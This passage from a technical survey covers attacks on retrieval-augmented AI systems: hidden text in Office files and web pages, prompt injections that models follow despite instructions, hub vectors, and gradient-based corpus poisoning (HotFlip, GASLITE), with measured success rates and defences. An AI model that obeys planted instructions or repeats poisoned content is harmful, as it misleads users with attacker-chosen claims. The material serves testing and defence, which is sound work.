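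A parser can also look safe because it misses much of the text. The library python-docx exposed only one of the eight Word mechanisms in Liu's tests, but in Li's it dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers and text boxes. A routine upgrade can also change what enters the corpus. Release 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc missed an off-page text box in every sample, and release 3.10 extracted it in every sample.

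Both studies then gave files to commercial AI products. Liu and colleagues made 210 documents from financial reports, each with a false fact that appeared in the extracted text but not when the file was opened in Office. They sent each document ten times to four APIs that accept Office files, for 8,400 trials, and counted a trial as a success when the answer attributed the false fact to the document. Success rates ranged from 48% to 76% across the APIs. In 840 trials with clean versions of the same documents, the false fact never appeared in an answer.

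The 8,400 trials provide less information than 8,400 independent trials would, because all ten repetitions gave the same result in 826 of the 840 pairings of a document with an API. The rates mostly reflect how many of the 21 mechanisms got through each service's file handling. For example, Kimi's 76% corresponds to 16 of the 21. A different choice of mechanisms would have given different rates.

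Li ran five attack scenarios ten times each on eight products, for a total of 400 trials. The attack succeeded in 64% of them, meaning that the response adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. How the file reached the model made a large difference. Anthropic's chat assistant was misled in 80% of trials but its coding agent, Claude Code, in only 24%, because the agent often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. When Li gave three models a standard parser's output directly, all three repeated the false reading every time, though they always answered correctly when given text from a clean file.

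For planted falsehoods, the parser seems to matter more than the model, probably because the model has no other version of the document to compare it with. Hidden commands may be different, since a model can refuse to carry them out.

In these product tests, the user also supplied the file and asked about it, so the rates of 64% and 76% don't measure whether the system would have retrieved it. In a shared knowledge base, a text that survives parsing must still be retrieved before it can affect an answer.

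### Hidden instructions in web pages

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) did include retrieval. Guo and Wei built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, indexed them for keyword and embedding search, and usually passed the top five results to a language model. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, and the success rate is the share of questions for which it followed a planted instruction anyway. An automatic detector scored the answers and agreed fairly well with human raters.

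The experiments tested two ways of cleaning the pages. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML. Unicode normalisation, as configured in these experiments, removes invisible characters and some look-alike letters. The last column is for both methods used together, with the model also required to cite a retrieved passage for each sentence.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All three defences |
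|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text styled to sit off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Each kind of cleaning worked on the mismatch it was designed for and did almost nothing elsewhere. Sanitising added about 3% to the response time and normalisation less than 0.5%, so there is little reason not to use both. The low rate for ARIA labels is harder to interpret, because the final answers don't show whether the loader, the retriever or the model was responsible.

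On 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation sites and forums, attacks without defences in place succeeded 22.7% of the time, or 28.9% when the researchers adapted their instructions. With all defences on, the two rates were 4.3% and 5.4%. About half of the attacks that got past the defences used instructions in the visible body of the page, which cleaning for hidden text isn't meant to remove.

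### Reading the page as an image

A system can avoid many of these mismatches by rendering each page as an image and extracting the text with optical character recognition (OCR), rather than using the stored text. Comments, metadata and off-page text don't appear in the image. If somebody has altered a font, OCR reads the letters a person sees instead of the stored codes.

Li's test of Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, shows how much it can help to read the rendered document as well as the extracted text. Two models that used only the extracted text were each misled in all 50 trials. Grok 4.6, which also had a vision model read the rendered document, was misled in none.

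OCR does not filter out instructions or false statements that are visible on the page. Although it closes some paths, it adds another because it can pick up text inside pictures, which an ordinary text parser would have skipped. It may also read very small or faint text that a person would overlook. Apparently for this reason, *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool for finding hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, blurs low-contrast areas before reading them.

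The system also has to read the actual pixels. Converting a file to PDF and extracting the PDF's text layer is not equivalent, and in one of Li's tests extremely small text got through a check that did this. OCR doesn't help much if the system adds its output to the extracted text, because the hidden text still enters the corpus.

The main drawback of Li's rendering check is that it is slow. It uses two rendering programs and an image-reading model, and took about 12 seconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for the parser markitdown. Processing 10,000 documents one at a time would take 33 hours instead of about 10 minutes. A single rendering program with ordinary OCR would probably be faster. Reading only the image also discards material that an operator may want, such as speaker notes, which Li found in 71% of a sample of presentations.

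Li's faster alternative applies the file format's own display rules without rendering the page. It takes about half a millisecond per document and recovered the visible text in another 28 attack files, though Li wrote both the tool and the files. It can't determine the layout of a slide, so nearly all presentations would still need rendering.

### How chunking splits or preserves a planted text

Chunking can split a planted text so that its payload is no longer in the same chunk as the text meant to get it retrieved. *Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning under realistic preprocessing, notes that an attacker usually doesn't know the chunk size and that a fragmented text is less likely to be retrieved.

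Many systems make neighbouring chunks overlap so that fewer sentences are cut in two, which also protects planted text. Suppose each chunk has $c$ tokens (the word pieces in which models count text) and shares $o$ tokens with the next. If a planted text of $L$ tokens, no longer than a chunk, starts at a random position, the chance that at least one chunk contains all of it is

$$P(\text{whole})=\min\left(1,\ \frac{c-L+1}{c-o}\right)$$

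When chunks overlap by 128 tokens, a 200-token text stays whole about 45% of the time with 256-token chunks and about 82% of the time with 512-token chunks. With this overlap, a text of up to 129 tokens always stays whole, whatever the chunk size. This may be why Guo and Wei, who used an overlap of 128, saw success rates change by at most 2.2 percentage points when they varied the chunk size from 256 to 768. Their result is weak evidence about longer texts or systems without overlap.

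Larger chunks keep the two parts together more often, but their embeddings are less focused. Some systems retrieve a small chunk and then give the model the neighbouring chunks or the whole document, which reunites parts that chunking had separated.

Chunking follows the order in which the parser outputs text, so the page layout doesn't reliably show which text will end up in the same chunk. In one of Li's examples, the parser Docling moved a floating text box containing the word "not" from the middle of a sentence to the end of the paragraph.

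### Comparing rendered and extracted text

A gray-box tester who can see the extracted text can look for these mismatches without access to any model. *PhantomLint* locates each block of extracted text on the rendered page, runs OCR on that area and lists the words that OCR did not find. The tester should also look for text on the page that is missing from the extraction, since a missing footer may have contained a safety limit. Numbers and reading order need their own checks because the words would still match if two parties to a contract had changed places.

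OCR makes mistakes, so the tester should first run the comparison on ordinary files to learn how many differences to expect. Flagging every hidden element would produce too many alarms. Liu and colleagues found at least one of their 21 constructions in 17.5% of 4,263 ordinary documents. Li's tool, which compares the extracted text with a reconstruction of what a person sees, flagged only 5 of 193 ordinary files (2.6%), and several of those contained a real mismatch.

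The tester can then put a different harmless marker in each place where the format can hold text, submit the file through the real upload path, and search the extracted text for every marker. The tester should search for invisible characters by their raw character codes, since the text will look normal on screen. The tester should also store the results with the parser's version, output format and settings, and run the same files again after each upgrade.

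Finally, the tester should look up the markers in the stored chunks to see which ones survived later cleaning and whether a visible sentence and a hidden one share a chunk. If they do, a question that matches the visible sentence will also retrieve the hidden one.

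## Why one stored text can lie close to many questions

A planted text that survives parsing and chunking still has to outrank the corpus's own texts. An outside attacker rarely knows how users will word their questions, and so wants a text that ranks highly for many wordings, or even for unrelated questions. Whether such a text can exist depends on the geometry of the embedding space and on how well the stored texts already answer the questions.

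### The score a planted text has to beat

For a question $q$, let $\tau_k(q)$ be the similarity of the $k$-th best clean text. Ignoring ties, a planted text $p$ enters the top-k when

$$\cos(q,p)>\tau_k(q)$$

This threshold depends on how closely the other texts in the corpus match the question. Chang, Bao and colleagues measured it separately in each of their 11 search collections.

An attacker with one planted text wants it to beat the threshold for as many questions as possible. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) simplify this aim to maximising the text's average similarity to a sample of questions, because an attacker who can't read the corpus doesn't know the thresholds.

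That simpler problem has an exact solution. Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the questions' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be their mean. For any vector $p$ of length 1,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p = m\cdot p = \|m\|\cos(m,p)\le\|m\|$$

The two sides are equal when $p$ points in the same direction as $m$. The best position is therefore the normalised mean, $m/\|m\|$, and the best possible average is the length of the mean. The square of that length is

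$$\|m\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_i\cdot q_j$$

which is the average cosine over all pairs of questions, counting each question's pairing with itself. The more alike the questions are, the higher one text can score against all of them.

Suppose the embeddings lie in a plane and the system passes only the best-matching text to the model ($k=1$). The embeddings of three questions point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, so their mean points at 40. The table compares a planted text at 40 degrees with one at 20 degrees.

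| Planted text at | Scores for the three questions | Average | Ranks first if the best clean text scores 0.70 | Ranks first if the best clean text scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.77, 1.00, 0.77 | 0.84 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 20° | 0.94, 0.94, 0.50 | 0.79 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The text at the mean has the higher average in both cases, but when the competition is stronger it ranks first for fewer questions. A second planted text at 80 degrees would cover the question that the text at 20 degrees misses. Choosing the best positions for several texts is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore use k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters, and aim one text at each cluster's mean.

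The average is still a useful guide, because as texts were optimised to raise it, the retrieval rate for questions held out of the optimisation also rose.

The ceiling of $\|m\|$ applies only when the system ignores vector length. If the system ranks by dot product without scaling the vectors to unit length, doubling the length of a planted vector doubles its score for every question. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product models more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity.

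### Hubs in high-dimensional spaces

Some stored items lie unusually close to many questions without anyone designing them to. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always $k$, because every point has $k$ neighbours, but the counts can be very unequal. Points with very high counts are called hubs.

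They generated 10,000 random points with coordinates between 0 and 1, and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other points. The skewness of these counts is zero if their distribution is symmetric and rises as a few points get very high counts. It was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to increase with the number of dimensions, though the effect was weaker than in the random data.

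One stored text can lie close to many questions because distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, where each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution. Most distances were about 25, and none was below 20. A point at the mean would be only about 17 (the square root of 300) from a typical point, which is closer than any other point would be.

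*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no stored vectors near the centre of real text embeddings, or near the centres of clusters within them. Natural hubs are only somewhat more central than other points, and they appear among nearest neighbours only modestly more often. In the combination of dataset and image encoder that *GICDM* (2026) found least affected by hubs, the top 1% of images appeared over four times as often as average among the five nearest neighbours of other images, while 10% never appeared. An attacker can create a much stronger hub by aiming for the empty centre.

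### Why crowded embeddings make hubs stronger

Cosine similarity compares only directions, so hubs form only if the directions also have a centre. Radovanović and colleagues found no such skew when they used cosine distance on bell-curve data. The directions of those points spread evenly around the origin, so none is more central than the rest. Points with coordinates between 0 and 1 did produce hubs under cosine distance, probably because their positive coordinates point them all into the same corner of the space.

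Text embeddings often have this second shape. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces the finding to 2019 measurements of the language models BERT and GPT-2, whose vectors lay in a narrow cone. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy. Training that pushes unrelated texts apart reduces it, but how much remains still varies widely between current models. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared toxic statements with randomly chosen search questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.69 in the embedding model E5 and 0.02 in MiniLM.

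None of those statements reached the top ten in either model, because crowding raises the scores of clean texts as well. A simplified model shows why it can still help an attacker. Suppose every question and every clean text has the same cosine $a$ with one shared direction. After removing that shared part, let $s$ be the cosine between what remains of the question and what remains of a clean text, which measures how specifically they match. A planted text that points in the shared direction scores $a$, and the clean text scores $a^2+(1-a^2)s$. The clean text ranks higher only if

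$$s>\frac{a}{1+a}$$

| Cosine with the shared direction ($a$) | Typical cosine between unrelated texts ($a^2$) | Specific match a clean text needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

In a crowded space, a clean text must therefore match the specifics of a question much more closely to outrank a planted text that matches no question in particular. The required match never exceeds 0.5 in this model, so a very good answer still ranks above the planted text.

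Experiments support this explanation but don't establish the cause. Among the cosine models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, the more crowded ones were easier to attack. They rightly present this as a correlation, since the models also differ in training and architecture. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) found that the centre of the questions on one topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.96 with the centre of all questions, across five encoders. A text aimed at one topic will therefore tend to score higher on others too.

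Good search results don't rule the problem out. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that crowding did little harm to ordinary retrieval when it came from repeating the same text, but much more when it came from joining texts with different meanings.

### One image, 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, deliberately built hubs for systems that search images or audio. These systems use encoders that map different kinds of input into one embedding space, so a written caption can retrieve a photo.

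In the main experiment, the corpus was 5,000 photos and the test questions were 25,000 captions. The researchers computed the mean embedding of 100 random captions. They then adjusted the pixels of an ordinary photo to bring its embedding closer to that mean, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. The attack was white-box because they used the encoder's gradients to choose the changes.

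With the encoder ImageBind, the altered photo ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. Across 100 separately built hubs, a hub ranked first for 85% of captions on average. The correct photo ranked first for 11% of captions, down from 48%, but it stayed in the top ten almost as often as before because one hub takes up only one place.

The mean caption had an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual captions, and the altered photo reached 0.392. Correct photos averaged only 0.311 with their own captions. ImageBind places images and texts in largely separate regions, so a random image has an average cosine of only 0.014 with texts. Moving one image towards the captions was therefore enough for it to score higher than most other images.

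Aiming at the mean also mattered. When the researchers aimed at the single most central caption instead, the hub ranked first for 12% of captions. Averaging more than 100 captions made little further difference.

The team also built hubs that target a single topic, by sorting the captions into 1,000 clusters and building hubs for individual clusters. Each hub ranked first for every caption in its cluster and for 8.6% of the others. The 100% rate within clusters is probably too high, because the team tested each hub on the same captions used to build it. When the team instead built the hubs from the captions of a video dataset, the hubs still ranked first for 91% of the matching photo captions.

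*When Global Gating Is Enough* reports a different result for text embeddings. Its searches found no vector that scored highly for one topic without standing out overall. The separation between images and text may explain this difference. The difference matters for hub detectors that use only overall retrieval counts.

Searching for images with an image was harder to attack, because the question and the stored items then lie in the same region and a hub faces stronger competition from them. On a set of bird photos, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of questions, though it entered the top ten for 88%. The 88% comes from a corpus of only 200 photos, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

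Zhang and colleagues also tested an image-search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, a vector database company. The attacker could upload photos but could not see the weights of the encoder, a proprietary variant of the public model CLIP, so the team built the hubs using a public version. On the bird photos, a hub ranked first for 7.5% of questions and entered the top five for 31.7%. If ranks were random, a photo would enter the top five of a 200-photo corpus about 2.5% of the time. The attack can therefore work through an ordinary upload, but a test on a tutorial application with so few photos doesn't establish how often it would work in a large commercial service.

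### Vectors placed at the centre of each cluster

Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the same geometry to text databases in what they call the Black-Hole Attack. The attacker computes a vector, attaches any text to it, and inserts the pair into the database, rather than writing a text for the system to embed.

In the main version, the attacker exports all the stored vectors, groups them into more than 3,000 clusters, and adds vectors very close to each cluster's mean. The attacker adds up to 1% of the database in total, or roughly 90,000 vectors for MS MARCO, a collection of about 9 million passages.

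The researchers tested three embedding models (Contriever, BGE and GTE) on three question-answering datasets, with 3,000 questions in each run. They measured how many of the top ten results were planted vectors and how many questions retrieved at least one planted vector. The table gives the results for exact search.

| Dataset | Model | Share of top-ten places taken | Questions with at least one planted vector in the top ten |
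|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 77% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 73% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | GTE | 68% | 90% |
| MS MARCO | Contriever | 55% | 72% |
| MS MARCO | BGE | 30% | 46% |
| MS MARCO | GTE | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 53% | 73% |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 58% | 80% |
| Natural Questions | GTE | 47% | 70% |

Three kinds of approximate index, which trade some accuracy for speed, gave similar results. The number of planted vectors mattered more than the kind of index. With Contriever on MS MARCO, cutting that number to 0.1% of the database reduced the planted vectors' share of top-ten places from 55% to 15%.

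Clustering also affected the results. When the researchers placed all the planted vectors around one global mean, still at 1%, they filled about 30% of the top-ten places. Real text collections cover many topics, and their overall mean may not be near any of them. The attack was also weaker for questions that closely matched clean texts, as expected from the ranking condition.

Li and colleagues prove a version of the distance argument for points that follow a single multidimensional bell curve. If the points vary equally in every direction and the space has enough dimensions, the mean is guaranteed, with 95% probability, to be nearer to a given point than any other stored point is. About 240 dimensions are enough for 100 points and about 390 for 100,000, so the requirement grows slowly with the size of the database. The theorem explains the mechanism but does not predict the rates in the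 table, because it gives a sufficient condition for stored points and real embeddings form many clusters.

They use "anisotropy" to mean that the points vary much more in some directions than in others. This weakens the hub because the space then behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. It can be confused with crowding around one shared direction, but a space can have either property without the other.

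An attacker who can't export the database can use public questions instead. The researchers collected questions from other datasets, embedded them with the target's model, grouped the embeddings into clusters, and placed a vector at the mean of each cluster. These planted vectors filled more than 30% of the top-ten results on 10 of 14 datasets. On several datasets they did better than vectors computed from the target's own texts, probably because questions differ from stored passages in form and lie in a somewhat different region of the embedding space. The attack did poorly on the four datasets where questions and passages lay in nearly the same region.

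A third version needs no access to the target. Some public datasets come with precomputed embeddings, and an attacker could upload an altered copy for others to download. On three such datasets, planted vectors made up 71% to 76% of the top-ten results.

### Who computes the vector

Someone who can write vectors directly has more power than someone who can only submit texts or images, because they can choose any point in the space and attach any words to it. The submitter has to find a text or image that the operator's encoder maps to the right place, and one may not exist.

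| Experiment | What the attacker adds | Where its vector comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Hole Attack, all versions | A vector with any text attached | The attacker chooses it |
| Zhang and colleagues, captions to photos | An image | An encoder whose weights the attacker has |
| Zhang and colleagues, Pinecone application | An image | An encoder whose weights the attacker lacks |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, text attack | A text | An encoder whose weights the attacker has |
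| Ben-Tov and Sharif, "perfect" attack | Nothing real | The researchers simulate a vector at each cluster's mean |

Most of the ingestion paths described earlier accept only content. When a customer files a ticket, the customer supplies the words and the company's encoder computes the embedding, so the Black-Hole results don't show what an attacker can achieve by filing one. The results apply when someone can write directly to the database or when an operator imports embeddings that somebody else computed.

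Images are easier to steer than text because pixel values can change in tiny steps. In the ImageBind experiment, the altered photo had an average similarity of 0.392, which is 86% of the 0.454 for a vector exactly at the mean. Text can change only by whole tokens, so an attacker has to search through possible replacements for each one. The attacker may also want the result to read naturally.

Operators can also use this difference to catch vectors written directly into the database. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding the whole corpus removes them, because the encoder gives the attached text a different vector, but they consider this too expensive to do often. It would take less computation to re-embed a random sample of stored texts with the same model and settings, then compare the results with the stored vectors. If 1% of the vectors are false, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of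 including at least one. This check would probably miss a handful of false vectors in a large database, and it can't catch a planted text that the operator's own encoder embedded.

A gray-box tester can estimate the danger from planted texts before writing any. The help-desk testers recorded the score of the fifth-ranked chunk for each of their 50 questions. If they can also obtain the questions' embeddings, they can compute the normalised mean of a separate sample of paper-jam questions and count how many of the 50 have a fifth-ranked chunk that it would outscore. Ben-Tov and Sharif use simulated vectors in a similar way to estimate the effect of attacks too large to run. The count isn't a strict upper limit, since a point away from the mean sometimes outscores the fifth-ranked chunk for more questions, as the one at 20 degrees did. A low count still means that, for most of the 50 questions,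 the existing answers outscore a text placed at the centre of the sample.

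## White-box experiments on text retrievers

An attacker who has an encoder's weights can compute the best vector for a planted text by taking the normalised mean of some question embeddings. Finding words that the encoder maps to that vector is harder, because text, unlike an image, can't change in tiny steps. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, count about $10^{135}$ possible passages of 30 tokens, far too many to try. They also warn that gradient descent in continuous space, which adjusts a model's input numbers freely, can end at a solution that no real text produces.

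### Swapping one token at a time

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, search for such a text through thousands of small edits. They start from a random 50-token passage in the corpus and look for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to a set $Q$ of training questions:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a')$$

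Here $E_q$ is the encoder for questions and $E_p$ the encoder for passages. Each step picks a random position in the passage and looks for a better token to put there. Running the encoder for every possible swap would be slow, so the method first estimates the effect of each swap using HotFlip, a 2018 technique for attacking text classifiers.

Before an encoder processes a passage, it looks up an input vector for each token. Let $e_t$ be the vector of the current token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the average similarity with respect to that vector. Replacing token $t$ with token $t'$ then changes the average similarity by approximately

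$$\Delta\approx(e_{t'}-e_t)\cdot g$$

Since $e_t\cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by $e_{t'}\cdot g$, which takes one gradient and one matrix multiplication.

Suppose the input vectors have only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 1) and $g$ is (0.2, −0.1). A candidate at (3, 1) has an estimated gain of 0.4, and a candidate at (1, −2) has an estimated gain of 0.3. The second candidate may still turn out to be better, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the encoder on the 100 most promising candidates and compares their actual similarities. Over 5,000 steps, it encodes half a million candidate passages. Trying all 32,500 tokens in the vocabulary that Su and colleagues assume would mean encoding more than 160 million.

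The gradient's estimate is fairly crude, but it works for drawing up a shortlist of swaps. When Su and colleagues compared estimated ranks with true ones, the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

One passage can rarely match every kind of question, so Zhong and colleagues group the training questions with k-means and optimise one passage for each group.

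### Success on unseen questions

The main test used Natural Questions, a dataset with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The researchers optimised the planted passages on its training questions and tested them on 3,452 others. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20, which is easier than reaching the top five, the cutoff for the help desk described earlier.

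In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the original code and wrote a faster version. The table gives the top-20 success rates on Natural Questions from both papers.

| Encoder | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun | 50 passages, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
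| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-MS is the same model after further training on MS MARCO. DPR and ANCE were trained on questions paired with relevant passages. These encoders are much harder to attack with one passage, but with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the original attack succeeded on at least half of the test questions for every encoder in the table.

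The rerun mostly confirms the original results, except for Contriever-MS. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper and asked about it, but got no reply. A single typing error seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the rerun also gave a much higher rate with 50 passages. The original figures probably understate how vulnerable this encoder is.

Both papers also report results on MS MARCO, but the reproduction's results are probably less precise than they look. Although it lists 6,980 test questions, all five of its single-run percentages are multiples of 1/43, as they would be if only 43 questions had been tested. The MS MARCO figures from Su and colleagues fit the same pattern.

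The faster version computes one gradient against the mean question instead of one for every question, because the average similarity depends only on that mean. On the same hardware, this cut the time per passage from about 4 hours to 15 minutes, or from 200 GPU hours to 12.5 for 50 passages.

The faster version's success rate varies more between runs when the attacker plants only one passage. Across five random starts against Contriever, its standard deviation was 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the original code.

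### Why Contriever is such an easy target

Contriever ranks passages by dot product, so passages with longer vectors tend to score higher. Li and colleagues found that passages optimised against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages in the same corpus. Dragon+, a more recent encoder, resisted the attack better, and the vectors of passages optimised against it were only 8% longer than ordinary ones.

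Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of vector length by switching Contriever from the dot product to cosine similarity, which ignores length. The success rate of the planted passages fell from 99.4% to zero. Contriever's very high rates therefore come largely from vector length and are a poor guide to encoders that normalise their vectors. The result doesn't show that cosine similarity makes an encoder safe, because the attacker had optimised the passages for the dot product.

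ColBERT stores a separate vector for each token of a passage. Fifty planted passages of 50 tokens reached its top 20 for 11.5% of questions, and passages of 250 tokens did so for 20.1%. Zhong and colleagues think longer passages help because a single swapped token has less influence on ColBERT's score.

### Other subjects, other retrievers

The passages optimised against Contriever also worked on subjects they were not written for. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages built from Natural Questions into eight other collections and searched those collections with Contriever.

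| Collection | Top-20 success rate |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 100.0% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 97.9% |
| Quora (forum questions) | 97.2% |
| MS MARCO (web questions) | 95.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 94.1% |
| TREC-COVID (biomedicine) | 90.0% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 76.1% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 69.6% |

The weakest result is for ArguAna, where each "question" is a whole argument, 193 words long on average. The attacker's training questions averaged nine words, which may explain part of the drop.

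Overlap with the training questions does not fully explain this success. For each test question, the researchers also tried inserting only the planted passage aimed at the closest group of training questions. In six of the eight collections, that one passage still succeeded on 72% to 98% of questions. The rate fell to 28.6% on SCIDOCS and 22.2% on ArguAna, so most of the successes there depended on passages aimed at other groups.

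Changing the encoder reduced success far more than changing the subject did. Passages built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against Contriever-MS, and never against encoders from other families. Li and colleagues tested every combination of seven encoders, and most success rates between different encoders were 0.0%. They suggest that the encoders represent tokens too differently for token swaps chosen with one encoder's gradient to work on another.

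The attack by Zhong and colleagues did not succeed against BM25, the keyword formula, on any test question. They tried planting the passages built for Contriever, and also fifty passages optimised for BM25 itself. The best BM25 passage for a group of questions was one common word repeated, such as 50 copies of "what". These passages failed because a word that many questions share usually occurs in many stored texts too, so it adds little to the score, and $k_1$ limits the benefit of repeating it.

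The 0% result applies to a text meant to match many questions. The experiment didn't test a passage that copies one known question, which would match that question's rare words as well as its common ones. Hybrid search is also a separate case, because a passage with no useful keywords can still enter through the embedding results. How much BM25 helps there depends on how the system merges the keyword and embedding results.

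### Keeping a message in the passage

In the experiments described so far, the optimiser could change every token, and the resulting passages were mostly nonsense. Such a passage can push useful results out of the top-k, but it contains very little information for the reader or the language model. To plant a particular claim, the attacker has to keep some of the text fixed.

Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a one-sentence conspiracy claim and optimised only the tokens after it. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 11.7% of questions with one passage, down from 84.2% without the claim. With ten passages, it succeeded on 59.6%, down from 98.1%.

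Later results suggest that better optimisation removes most of this penalty. In a test by Ben-Tov and Sharif on a retriever using the encoder E5, the attacker planted one passage about a topic. The passage entered the top ten results for 53% of questions when it began with a fixed message, and for 59% without one. The difference was small compared with the variation between topics and runs. The attacker had optimised for these same questions, so both rates are probably too high for new questions, but the comparison between them is fair.

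### Better searches for the same vector

HotFlip chooses positions at random, so it can return to a position where it has just found no improvement. Su and colleagues' approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD) searches all positions together. For a 30-token passage and a shortlist of 150 swaps, it takes the five most promising tokens at each position. If none of them helps, it moves on to the next five. In an experiment on Contriever, AGGD's shortlist contained the best available swap more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

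AGGD's advantage in retrieval depended on the encoder. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, it raised the top-20 success rate against ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%. Against Contriever the rate rose only from 91.1% to 92.5%, and against the DPR encoder trained on Natural Questions it stayed near 2%.

Choosing candidate swaps at random instead of by gradient still gave 80.2% against Contriever. This baseline needs similarity scores to decide which swaps to keep, but no gradient, so an attack on a weak encoder may not require its weights.

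The ANCE figures also show how much corpus size matters. HotFlip's 65.7% comes from a sample of 10,000 passages. On the full 2.7 million, Zhong and colleagues got 1.0% with one passage, even though their passage was longer and they ran more steps. Most of the difference is probably due to competition from the other passages, so the two papers' rates should not be used to rank the methods against each other.

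GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, makes several swaps for each gradient it computes. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the passage, which makes the estimate depend less on the passage's current wording. Its third change addresses a practical problem that earlier work had largely ignored.

An optimiser works with tokens, but an attacker submits text, which the operator's software splits into tokens again. If the optimiser chooses the tokens "in" and "put" but the vocabulary also contains "input", the encoder will receive that single token instead, and the similarity may fall. Some optimised passages contain control markers, such as the one that stands for a masked word, and real software may treat these as ordinary characters. GASLITE leaves out these markers and discards any candidate whose tokens would change when the software splits its text again. In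 a test on one topic, dropping the check for changed tokens lowered the success rate from 85% to 74%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then compared the methods using text, giving each the same fixed message and the same number of optimised tokens. They planted ten passages about one topic among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO and counted how many unseen questions on the topic retrieved at least one of these passages in the top ten results. Averaged over nine encoders, GASLITE succeeded on roughly 60% of questions, the method of Zhong and colleagues on 16%, and passages filled with sample questions on 1%.

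GASLITE took up to 67 minutes per passage on a consumer graphics card. Ten passages would therefore take less than half a day, and an attacker can reuse them on other corpora that use the same encoder. This much computing time seems practical for an attacker with a serious purpose.

All of these methods tend to produce text that looks wrong to a person unless the attacker adds a constraint on style. The language model GPT-2 could separate Zhong and colleagues' passages from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that theirs have the same weakness. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a fluency term to the objective, the passages read more like ordinary sentences and kept most of their success against E5.

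### Which encoders resist

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked all nine encoders in the same way, so their results are the most useful for comparing the encoders. The search-quality column gives nDCG@10, a standard measure that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. The attack columns give the share of unseen questions with a planted passage in the top ten. In the last column, simulated vectors at the centres of the question groups replace the planted texts.

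| Encoder | Similarity | Search quality | 10 passages, one topic | 100 passages, any topic | 100 simulated vectors, any topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 20.6 | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 40.7 | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
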